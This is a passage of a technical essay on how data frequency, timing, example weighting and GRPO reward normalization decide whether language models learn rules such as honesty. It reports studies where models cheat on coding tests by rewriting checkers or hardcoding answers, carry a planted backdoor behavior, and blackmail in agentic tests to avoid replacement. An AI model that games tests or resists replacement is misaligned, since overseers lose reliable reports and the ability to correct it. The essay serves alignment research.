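In the experiments so far, a few hundred examples could be enough, but Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a case where models learned almost nothing from thousands of repetitions. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each biography gave five facts, such as birth city and employer. They counted a fact as learned if the model could complete a sentence about it exactly.

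A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies learned almost none of them when they made up 25% or less of the training mixture. Above 30%, its accuracy climbed steadily. A 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many biographies learned almost nothing at 30% and about 80% of the facts at 40%. When the share was held fixed, models below a certain size also learned almost nothing, while somewhat larger ones learned most of the facts.

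Longer training did not remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the small model on each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. As they lowered the share, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion at first, then faster than exponentially.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training spends it where it reduces the average error most, like a traveler who packs a small bag with the most useful items. Suppose the error on web text falls with capacity *M* as *A* × *M*^(−*α*), plus a constant. A little extra capacity then reduces that error at a rate of *αA* × *M*^(−*α*−1). If *r* is the biographies' share of the mixture and *v* is how much a unit of capacity reduces the error on them, a model that has so far used all its capacity on web text gains by storing biographies only when

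*rv* > (1 − *r*) × *αA* × *M*^(−*α*−1)

Below that point, web text is the best use of every unit of capacity and the biographies get none, which is why learning starts abruptly. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so the right-hand side is smaller and the critical share is lower. Gu and colleagues found that the critical share falls as a power of model size, both for the invented biographies and for real facts from Wikipedia.

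The value *v* depends on how often each fact appears. With more biographies in the same share of the mixture, each one appears less often and is less worth storing. The researchers therefore discarded a random subset of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often, and the model learned more biographies in total.

This helps to reconcile the threshold with the result of Souly and colleagues. A single link between a phrase and a response takes up very little capacity, while 320,000 biographies contain more than a million unrelated facts. A rule such as "report failed tests honestly" looks more like the single link. It is short and helps to predict the right behavior in many situations, and current models are vastly larger than 70 million parameters, so its threshold may be very low. But even a short rule may have a threshold. Gu and colleagues found the same sudden jumps when they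 trained small models to calculate the slope of a line between two points, which takes only a short procedure.

If some constraints do have a threshold, the frequency-gap argument is stronger than if outcome training simply diluted them. A company could keep adding outcome training to its mixture with little effect on a rule, then find that its next model has not learned the rule at all. Tests on small models would also be misleading, because a share too low for a small model may be ample for a large one.

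### Early or late

The same examples can have different effects depending on when in training they come. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. They added artificial documents, making up about 1% of the text, to some training sets. These documents showed AI systems behaving well when the stakes are high. The models were given questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The documents cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions about scenarios that the documents did not cover.

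These figures are for about 5.5 billion tokens of documents spread over the whole of training. In a second schedule, 500 million tokens of documents appeared only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the run, when developers switch to higher-quality text. In a third, the same 500 million tokens made up half of the final billion tokens of training. The later schedules changed the models' choices most, although they used an eleventh as many document tokens.

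That is evidence against total count as the deciding factor, but the third schedule also raised the documents' share from 1% to 50%. The midtraining schedule gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same midtraining mixture as the first schedule and left out only the 5 billion tokens of earlier documents. Those earlier documents seem to have added nothing to the effect at the end of pretraining.

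Spreading the documents throughout training may have helped the behavior last, however. Tice and colleagues put all the models through the same fine-tuning, which included general safety examples. Afterwards, the model with documents throughout training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model with documents only at the end. With one training run per schedule, a two-point gap is too small to rank the schedules. Fine-tuning could even reverse an effect. Adding documents about AIs behaving badly throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but after fine-tuning, that model chose misaligned actions less often than a model without the documents.

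Souly and colleagues also found that ordinary data barely weakened the behavior when mixed in with the planted examples, but gradually wore it away when training on it came afterwards. A constraint learned before a long stretch of outcome training may therefore be more fragile than one practiced during it. Later isn't always better, though, as models in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) were safest in ordinary use when the safety data first appeared around the middle of pretraining.

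### A few examples that point the other way

A small share of examples has its largest effect when it contradicts what the model learned before. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied this with an invented task, assigning crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of rules for choosing crews fairly. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit lead to the same crew. In new cases where they lead to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In ordinary conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

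Only 2% of the examples favored profit, but the other 98% fit both goals equally well. Every example that could distinguish the goals therefore favored profit, so the 2% figure understates how strongly the training data favored it.

Another experiment tested contrary examples on models that were also trained to do the opposite. Baines and colleagues repeated part of *Model Spec midtraining*, a 2026 study by Chloe Li and colleagues. They fine-tuned models that Li and colleagues had midtrained on documents about a written specification of good conduct, using nearly 10,000 answers that follow the specification. They then replaced some of the answers with ones that go against it. The test casts the model as an AI agent inside a company. Its score is the fraction of runs in which the model takes a harmful action, such as blackmail, to avoid being replaced or to protect its goal.

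Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.06 when none of the answers went against the specification, 0.31 when 2% did and 0.67 when 20% did. The last figure matches the model's score before any of this training, so 20% contrary answers were enough to remove the whole benefit. At 2%, or about 200 answers, they removed two-fifths of it. Midtraining offered some protection, since without it the score at 2% was 0.65. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its original score only when 80% of the answers were contrary.

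Li and colleagues had found midtraining much more robust to contrary answers. Baines and colleagues trace the disagreement to the model's score before it trained on any contrary answers. In Li and colleagues' robustness test, the midtrained model started at about 0.50, already close to the untreated model's 0.70, so the score had little room to rise. But Li and colleagues report 0.05 for the same condition elsewhere in their study. Baines and colleagues got 0.03 when they tested the fine-tuned model that Li and colleagues had released, and 0.06 with their own fine-tuning. These results support the steeper curve that Baines and colleagues found, but they had to rebuild the training code and the contrary answers, which Li and colleagues had not released, and the differences could have affected the result.

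Contrary examples can also work in favor of a rule. Souly and colleagues planted a behavior in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its success rate dropped below 30% after they fine-tuned the model on about 100 examples that opposed the behavior. If a few contrary examples damage a rule, a developer may be able to repair some of the damage with equally few corrective examples.

### From installing a behavior to generalizing it

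These experiments mainly show how much data it takes to install a behavior. Souly and colleagues tested their models with the phrase they had used in training, and Gu and colleagues tested the facts they had trained on. The mixtures with 5, 10 and 20% cheats produced different amounts of cheating in the number game used for training. A model can pass all such tests without having a general disposition.

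Some of the researchers also tested whether cheating spread to other tasks, with mixed results. Khalifa and colleagues gave their models HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after reinforcement learning. In the number game the models had cheated mostly by rewriting the checking program, but here they wrote the expected answers into their code. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning, so almost all of its spread came from reinforcement learning. The researchers did not repeat this test with different shares of cheats in training, so it cannot show how spread depends on that share.

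The charter rules generalized less well. The midtraining documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but in one experiment the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air learned those five fully and followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without charter documents.

In a similar test with an invented programming language, Baines and colleagues found that extra examples of some rules made a model follow other rules less often. After midtraining on documents about the language, GLM-4.5-Air followed one set of four rules in 75% of test problems and another set of four in 76%. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples of the second set only, it followed that set in 91% of problems and the first set in 50%.

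## Whether a rare large signal can replace many small ones

The experiments so far varied how many examples a model trained on and let each example count equally. A developer could instead leave a rule's examples rare and make each one count for more, by multiplying its error in supervised training or by attaching a heavy fine in reinforcement learning. To a first approximation,

total push on the parameters = number of examples × average update from each

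so one example at weight ten should do the same work as ten examples at weight one. If that held in practice, the frequency-gap argument would lose much of its force, because a developer could make up for any shortage of constraint signals by turning up their weight.

### Extra copies and extra weight

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that adding copies of rare examples and giving them extra weight are exactly equivalent if gradient descent computes every step from the whole dataset. But large models train on small random batches, and a rare example appears in only some of them. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) showed in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* that, with such batches, the two methods produce steps with the same average but very different variance.

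Suppose one kind of example makes up 1% of the data, the developer wants it to have 10% of the influence, and each batch holds a single example. The developer can add copies until these examples appear in one step in ten, each producing an update of size 1. Alternatively, the developer can leave them at one step in a hundred and weight each one to produce an update of size 10. Their average contribution per step is 0.1 either way, but the variance is 0.1 × 1² − 0.1² = 0.09 with copies and 0.01 × 10² − 0.1² = 0.99 with extra weight, which is 11 times as large.

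High variance does harm because a single step can be too long. In one example by An and colleagues, a parameter can settle in either of two valleys in the error, at −1 or at 1. Training should end at 1, where the valley is deeper, but the data that pull the parameter there make up only 10% of the sample, so they carry a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, each of these weighted examples moves the parameter by three times its distance from the valley floor, so it lands twice as far away on the other side. A parameter that starts at 1.1 goes to 0.8, then 1.4, 0.2 and 2.6, and the fifth step takes it to −2.2, in the shallower valley. If the rare examples are copied instead of weighted, each step covers half the remaining distance and the parameter stays near 1. A lower learning rate would also prevent the overshoot, but it would slow all other learning.

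Tests on real data show the same pattern, though the differences are modest. An and colleagues trained a small network to predict which bank customers would open a term deposit, using data in which those who didn't outnumbered those who did by almost eight to one. The network trained with extra copies of the rarer customers ranked a customer who opened a deposit above one who didn't 95.2% of the time, compared with 93.1% when the rarer customers were given extra weight instead and 92.8% with neither change.

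Li, Xu and colleagues trained a translation model on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones, giving the Romanian pairs either extra weight or extra copies. The model learned Romanian faster with extra copies, and the size of the gradient varied much less between batches (a variance of 0.62, compared with 2.25 for extra weight). Given enough steps, both methods reached the same error on new sentences. When French replaced Czech, however, heavy repetition made the model overfit the Romanian pairs before it had finished learning French. It kept improving on those pairs while getting worse at new sentences.

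Neither extra weight nor extra copies of a few examples works as well as ten different examples. Extra weight makes training noisier, and Byrd and Lipton found that its effect can fade over a long training run. Extra copies make the model more likely to memorize the few examples it has instead of learning a general disposition.

### How Adam treats rare examples

Plain gradient descent is not what most language models use. They train with Adam, an optimizer that gives each parameter its own step size:

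step = *η* × (running average of the gradient) / √(running average of the squared gradient)

Here *η* is the learning rate. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that this division especially helps with rare words. They trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and sorted the words it had to predict into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group.

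Random batches were not the cause. On smaller models, the same gap appeared when every step used all the data. Kunstner and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which each word has its own parameter. If *π* is the word's share of the text, gradient descent leaves this much of the error after *t* steps:

remaining error = (1 − *ηπ*)^*t*

With *η* = 1, a word with a 10% share has almost no error left after 100 steps, a word with a 1% share has 37% of its error left, and a word with a 0.1% share has 90%. Raising *η* to suit the rare words would make the steps for common words overshoot. Adam avoids this problem because a word's share scales the top and bottom of the fraction in Adam's update equally, and so cancels out.

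This seems to remove frequency from the calculation altogether, but the cancellation requires that each batch contain every word and that each parameter respond to only one word. Honesty probably has no parameters to itself. Adam's formula also gives a different result when batches are small. Suppose each batch holds one example, one example in 100 is rare, and Adam's averages cover many hundreds of steps. A common example has a gradient of 1, and a rare example has a gradient equal to its weight. The average pushes, in units of *η*, are then:

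| Rare examples | Rare push on a parameter of their own | Rare push on a shared parameter | Common push on the shared parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, weight 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 100, weight 10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 1 in 100, weight 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10, weight 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Giving the rare examples more weight makes no difference to a parameter that only they affect, because Adam divides the weight out. On a shared parameter, a weight of 10 multiplies the push from the rare examples by seven and cuts the push from the common ones by about 30%. Raising the weight to 100 adds little more to the rare push and reduces the common push to a tenth of its original size. Under Adam, ten times as many rare examples at weight 1 do better than a weight of 10 in every column, even before accounting for overfitting and long-run fading.

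Kunstner and colleagues mainly studied how fast a network fits its training data. Their results show that Adam helps a model learn rare regularities, but not whether the model then applies them in unfamiliar situations.

### From reward to update

In reinforcement learning, the size of an update depends on the reward. The standard policy-gradient method takes each attempt and changes the parameters by

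change = *η* × *A* × (the direction that makes the attempt more probable)

*A* is the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than a baseline, such as the average score. If *A* is negative, the update makes the attempt less probable. In the simplest version, *A* is the reward minus the baseline, so a very large reward or penalty produces a very large update.

Large rewards can dominate training. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one network on 57 Atari video games, some of which award far more points than others. The network's median score was 0.3%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. They attribute the low score to games with large returns dominating the updates.

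A common remedy is to clip rewards to a small fixed range, which raised the median to 59.7%. But clipping changes the goal, because if no reward is negative, the network learns to collect rewards as often as possible instead of collecting the largest total. Clipping therefore makes frequency matter more, as the frequency-gap argument assumes it does. Hessel and colleagues instead put all the games on one scale, using a running mean and standard deviation of the returns in each game. With this method, called PopArt, the median reached 107.0% on the unclipped scores.

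Developers of language models often normalize rewards too, but within a single task. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and attempt *i* with reward *Rᵢ* gets the advantage

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by ten, so its value stays the same. A penalty can only be large relative to the other differences in reward within its group.

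### A fine with a ceiling

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. Four succeed and earn 1, and four fail and earn 0. One of the successful attempts broke a rule, and the grader subtracts a fine from its reward. The advantages are:

| Fine | Rule-breaker | Clean success | Failure | Gap between clean success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −0.77 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 2.07 |
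| 4 | −2.45 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 10 | −2.62 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 100 | −2.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

A penalty of 1 cancels the reward for success, so the rule-breaking attempt gets the same advantage as a failed attempt. A penalty below about 0.57 would leave its reward above the group's average, and the update would make rule-breaking more likely. Raising the penalty from 1 to 4 makes the advantage much more negative, but raising it from 4 to 100 makes it only 8% more negative, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation in the denominator.

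A larger penalty on one attempt weakens what the model learns from the rest of the group. With a penalty of 10, the failed attempts have a positive advantage, so the update makes them more likely too. With a penalty of 100, the model learns to avoid whatever the penalized attempt did, but almost nothing about the difference between working and broken code.

For one outlier among *G* attempts, the advantage can't go below −√(*G* − 1), which is −2.65 for eight attempts and −7.94 for 64. (Implementations that use the sample standard deviation have a slightly tighter limit, −2.47 for eight attempts.) GRPO also usually clips the update, so it stops pushing an action's probability once that probability has changed by a set fraction. If a company tried to teach a rule through one very large penalty, most of the penalty would therefore have no effect.

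Small penalties can also reach the ceiling. If all eight attempts succeed and one of them breaks a rule, the rule-breaker's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 100, 1 or 0.01, because the attempts' rewards don't differ in any other way. A rule can therefore have its strongest effect on tasks that the model has already mastered. On tasks that the model solves about half the time, the same small penalty has little effect on the advantage because the reward difference between success and failure is much larger.

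### Attempts that all score alike

If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts is silent with probability

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

They applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using the rates at which Llama-3.1-8B solved them. With eight attempts per problem, 44% of groups would be silent, and with 64 attempts, 17% still would be. In a simplified training run with one adjustable number per problem, the share of silent groups rose toward 100% as the model mastered the problems.

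A count of rewards therefore overstates how often the model learns from them, and the same is true of constraints. If a grader checks every attempt for a violation but the model breaks the rule in only 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no violation, and the model learns nothing about the rule from them. If 1,000 groups each carry both an outcome reward and a check for the rule, scored separately, and the tasks resemble Big-Math, the model will learn something about getting results from about 560 groups and something about the rule from about 77. The outcome reward produces updates about seven times as often, even though both signals are equally common in the mixture. This difference disappears once the model solves nearly all the tasks, because a task it solves 99% of the time also gives it nothing to learn from in 92% of groups.

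Even a group with mixed results may produce only a weak update. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick proved that the strength of a GRPO update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, where *k* is the number of successes and *G* is the group size. This strength multiplies the average difference between the directions that favor the successful and the failed attempts. In a group of eight, an even split gives 0.5, and a group where only one attempt differs from the rest gives 0.33. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the update strength for a rule that the model breaks 1% of the time is about 6% of the strength for a task that it solves half the time. With very large groups, it would be 20%. A developer could therefore strengthen the signal from a rarely broken rule by sampling more attempts per task, though this would not have a similar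 effect on tasks with success rates near 50%.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that in actual training runs with eight attempts per prompt, the hardest prompts produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for the easy ones. The hard prompts mainly lacked opportunities to contribute. When they did contribute, dividing by the standard deviation scaled their rewards up by about 17% more than those of easy prompts.

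Developers have an incentive to make sure outcome rewards keep producing updates. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with uniform scores and samples replacements, and a company can also replace solved problems with harder ones. To do the same for a rule, developers would have to seek out tasks that tempt the model to break it. Without such tasks, the rule produces fewer and fewer updates while outcome rewards keep producing them.

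The lack of a training signal on a rule partly corrects itself, though. If outcome training erodes the rule, violations reappear and the penalty takes effect again. But this protects the rule only in situations that training covers and against violations that the grader can detect.

### Scoring the rule separately

Several methods try to let the developer control how much weight a rule gets. The simplest is Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This was meant to correct a bias toward tasks that are very easy or very hard, but it also preserves the size of fines. In the example with eight attempts, a fine of 10 gives the rule-breaker an advantage of −8.25, and the gap between a clean success and a failure stays at 1 whatever the fine.

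However, removing GRPO's division can harm a rule whose reward is small. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools. The model earned between −3 and 3 for correct calls and 0 or 1 for following the required format. After ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format. Without the division, none did, although the model learned to make correct calls about as well. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that format matters most when the attempts are equally correct, and GRPO's division magnifies those small differences.

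Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and rescales the sum over the whole batch. They designed it to preserve distinctions that a single total loses. For example, if one of two attempts earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it satisfied one goal or both, while GDPO gives it a larger advantage for satisfying both. In the tool-calling test, GDPO raised the share of correctly formatted outputs to 81% and made the calls more accurate.

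In the earlier example, separate normalization gives the successes 1 and the failures −1 for the outcome, and gives the rule-breaker −2.65 and the others 0.38 for the rule. Before the final rescaling, the gap between a clean success and a failure is 2 no matter how heavily the developer weights the rule. The rescaling still shrinks other signals when the rule's weight is large, but it spreads the reduction over the batch instead of removing what the model could learn from one task.

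Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyzed what goes wrong when a developer adds up rewards and fines before normalizing. A rule's effective weight in a group is then

effective weight = nominal weight × (spread of the rule's scores) / (spread of the total scores)

where "spread" means standard deviation. If the attempts hardly differ in whether they keep the rule, its effective weight is small however high the developer sets the nominal one. Changing the weight of one rule also alters the total, and with it the effective weight of everything else.

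They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model that plans routes for a simulated car. The training process automatically raised a rule's weight while the model broke that rule too often. When it added the scores together before normalizing them, the weight on staying within the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the model still missed the 99% target and kept improving its progress along the route. It stayed within the drivable area in 89% of real scenes, compared with 93% when each score was normalized separately, though separate normalization somewhat reduced progress along the route. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) also combines separate normalization with weights that grow when a model violates a constraint, because fixed weights can't guarantee a particular rate of compliance.

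Even with separate normalization, changing a reward's weight may not have the effect the developer intends. Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1-7B for answering mathematics problems correctly and for keeping its responses under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, under either GRPO or GDPO. The model exceeded it clearly more often on AIME, a set of competition problems, only when they cut the weight to a quarter. Keeping responses short was much easier than solving the problems, and the model learned the easier goal first almost regardless of that goal's weight.

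Making one reward conditional on the other worked better. When short responses earned a reward only if the answer was also correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53% to 58%, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12%. This suggests that rewarding success only when the model has kept a rule can protect the rule without a huge penalty. In the example with eight attempts, a penalty of 1 does this. But the method can work poorly when there are many rules and the model often breaks one. Girgis and colleagues tried a driving reward that fell to zero after any serious violation, and the model's overall score dropped from 0.65 before reinforcement learning to 0.61. With separately normalized constraints, the score rose to 0.77. They attribute the drop to lost information, since an attempt that breaks one rule scores the same as one that does everything wrong.

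### Equal rewards, unequal gradients

Even if a developer balances the number of examples and the size of the advantages, the updates can still differ greatly between tasks, because each advantage multiplies a gradient, and some attempts have much larger gradients than others. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured this while training language models with GRPO on several tasks, sampled equally often. With Qwen2.5-7B, the squared length of the average gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming problems as for MATH, a set of mathematics problems. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, the squared length was up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for the others, so the gradient itself was up to about 5.7 times as long.

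The tasks with the largest gradients weren't the ones on which the model had most to learn. Programming had one of the smallest improvements in reward, and arithmetic barely improved after early training, though its gradient remained the largest. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with large gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics datasets, it fell from 69.7% to 66.0%.

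Average reward, prompt and response length, and advantage size did not explain the differences in gradient size between tasks. Advantages tracked gradient size within a task, but across tasks the same average advantage went with very different gradients. So a developer can't tell how hard a signal pushes on the model just from how often it occurs and how large its advantages are.

All of the tasks in this experiment rewarded outcomes, so a developer would have to measure the gradient from a penalty for lying during training to find out whether it was unusually large or small. The gradient from arithmetic was 5.7 times as large as the gradient from harder mathematics. If the penalty's gradient were larger than a typical outcome reward's by the same factor, the penalty could occur about a sixth as often and still contribute as much to the average update.

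## When an easy regularity beats a more reliable one

A network may learn only one of two regularities even when both appear in every training example and earn the same reward. Researchers who study shortcut features explain this with two properties. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. The two are hard to separate in natural data. For example, networks trained on ImageNet photos identify objects mainly by texture, so they might mistake a wrinkled, hairless cat for an elephant. They could rely on texture because it is easier to extract than shape, or just because it predicts the labels in those photos well.

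### Setting the two properties separately

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated artificial data in which they could change one property without changing the other. Every example has a label *y*, which is 1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: *s* for the shortcut feature and *c* for the core feature. The researchers draw each number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on *yμ*. The number's sign serves as a guess at the label, and the feature's predictivity is the probability that this guess is right:

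predictivity = Φ(*μ*)

Φ(*μ*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *μ*. The core feature always has a predictivity of 90%, so its *μ* is 1.28. A shortcut with a predictivity of 85% has a *μ* of 1.04. The random parts of the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6, so the two features are often wrong on the same examples.

The network sees only a list of 100 numbers:

input = *α* × *s* × (one random direction) + *c* × (another random direction)

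The amplification *α* sets the shortcut's availability. Raising *α* to 64 makes the shortcut account for far more of the input, but the shortcut's sign matches the label just as often. In other experiments, the researchers made a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network, so the classifier had to undo those layers to recover it.

An ideal classifier would also make some use of the shortcut. For the 85% shortcut, the best weights on *s* and *c* are in the ratio of 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27 to 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 = 0.66, whatever the amplification. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with this ideal. They test it on a grid of 900 combinations of *s* and *c* and count how often its answers match the sign of each. If the matching fractions are *p*ₛ for the shortcut and *q* for the core feature, their measure amounts to

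reliance = |2*p*ₛ − 1| − |2*q* − 1|

A classifier that uses only the shortcut has a reliance of 1, because its predictions match the shortcut every time and the core feature half the time. A classifier that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the ideal classifier's.

### What the networks relied on

When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they also overused a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can outweigh predictivity, citing a network with a bias of 0.53. But a positive bias only means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the ideal classifier does. For the 85% shortcut, the ideal classifier's reliance works out to about −0.67, so a network would need a bias above about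 0.67 to rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. With an 85% shortcut amplified 64 times, the bias also grew as the researchers added layers. Their theory of very wide two-layer networks likewise predicts no bias in a linear network, whereas a ReLU network favors the more available feature if its amplification times its *μ* is larger than the other feature's. Amplifying the 85% feature 1.24 times would be enough for the network to favor it over the 90% feature. However, the theory gives only the direction of the bias and assumes very little noise, which Lim and colleagues consider risky because real clusters are widely scattered.

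"Strength" in Lim and colleagues' formula combines availability with predictivity, which explains why the formula seems to conflict with the result for linear networks. In the formula, a stronger pattern has more effect even in a linear network. But a pattern there can get stronger while the noise stays the same, which also makes it a more reliable guide to the label. Amplification scales a feature and its noise together, and a linear network can cancel that scaling with a smaller weight.

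Hermann and colleagues found the same bias in images. They trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its color was less predictive. On Waterbirds, they kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much further than an ideal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or color from the background raised that accuracy.

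### Gradient starvation

An available feature can stop a network from learning another one, though it doesn't always. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) described one way this can happen, which they called gradient starvation. A network learns only from its remaining errors, so a feature that quickly produces the right answers leaves little error for learning a slower one.

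A linear classifier with two perfectly predictive features shows the effect. Both features appear in every example, the fast one with strength *a* and the slow one with strength *b*. Together they give the correct label a score of *g*. With cross-entropy loss, the pushes on their weights are

push on the fast feature's weight = *a* / (1 + e^*g*)

push on the slow feature's weight = *b* / (1 + e^*g*)

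Both pushes depend on the same *g*, so when the fast feature raises the score, the slow feature's push collapses too. The table shows the result for *b* = 1, with the same amount of training in every row:

| Strength of the fast feature | Total score *g* | Slow feature's part of the score | Confidence from the slow feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | 7.7 | 7.7 | 99.95% |
| 1 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 98.5% |
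| 3 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 10 | 12.3 | 0.12 | 53% |

In the last row, the network classifies every training example with near-total confidence. Given an input with only the slow feature, it does little better than chance, even though that feature was present and correct throughout training.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues studied a version in which the slow feature is rare. Every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction *λ* of them also contain a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class. Once the network's confidence in the common feature alone reaches 1 − *δ*, its confidence in the rare feature alone is at most

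1 / (1 + e^(−*λ* ln((1 − *δ*)/*δ*)))

When confidence in the common feature is 99.99%, this limit is 99% if the rare feature appears in half the examples, 72% if it appears in a tenth and 52% if it appears in a hundredth. Rarity is a bigger disadvantage here than for a pattern with its own examples, where frequency gives the common pattern only a fixed head start. A rule that appears only in attempts that also succeed at the task could be in the same position as the rare feature.

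But their experiment doesn't separate rarity from difficulty. They brightened all the dog pictures in a training set and darkened all the cats. The network then classified similarly altered pictures perfectly but got only 43.2% of the original ones right. The researchers attribute this to brightness appearing more often than features such as whiskers, but brightness is also much easier to extract.

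Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the effect more generally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two slightly overlapping features in a simplified wide network trained with cross-entropy. In their numerical example, the second feature's strength stays at 2. As the first's rises from 2 to 6, the network responds more to the first and less to the second.

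Their remedy is a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that no error remains. On CelebA, a version of this penalty raised accuracy on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training pictures, from 40% to 83%. On Colored MNIST, a set of colored digits, the penalty raised accuracy from 24% to 68% on digits for which the researchers had reversed the link between color and label. But the Colored MNIST result is weak evidence that an easy regularity beat a more reliable one, because color was the more reliable guide in training. Color predicted 80 to 90% of the labels, while a digit's shape could predict at most 75% because a quarter of the labels were wrong.

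Starvation cannot fully explain shortcuts, though, because in Lim and colleagues' analysis a common feature keeps much of its influence even under a very strong penalty of this kind.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures starvation outside classification, in networks that researchers use to break another model's internal signals into separate features. A constant offset in such a network can learn the average signal. Trained alone, the offset captured about 99% of that average within 120,000 steps. Trained alongside the rest of the network, it learned more slowly and had captured only about 87% after a million steps, partly because other components had already removed much of the error.

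*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) finds a similar effect in transformers, the type of network behind language models. One part of the network can memorize answers before another part, called attention, learns which inputs matter. The paper proves an upper limit on attention's learning signal that shrinks with the square root of the error. If memorization cuts the error to a hundredth of its earlier value, the limit falls to a tenth of its own, other things being equal.

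Starvation in the strict sense needs two features that can explain the same right answer, but some recent papers use the term more loosely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that common, easy words starve rare, important ones. But predicting a common word correctly doesn't remove the error on a rare word elsewhere in the sentence. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that syntax masks meaning because training pushes harder in syntactic directions. In its simplified model, though, progress in one direction doesn't change the error in another, so meaning is just slower to learn.

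### A perfect feature that networks ignored

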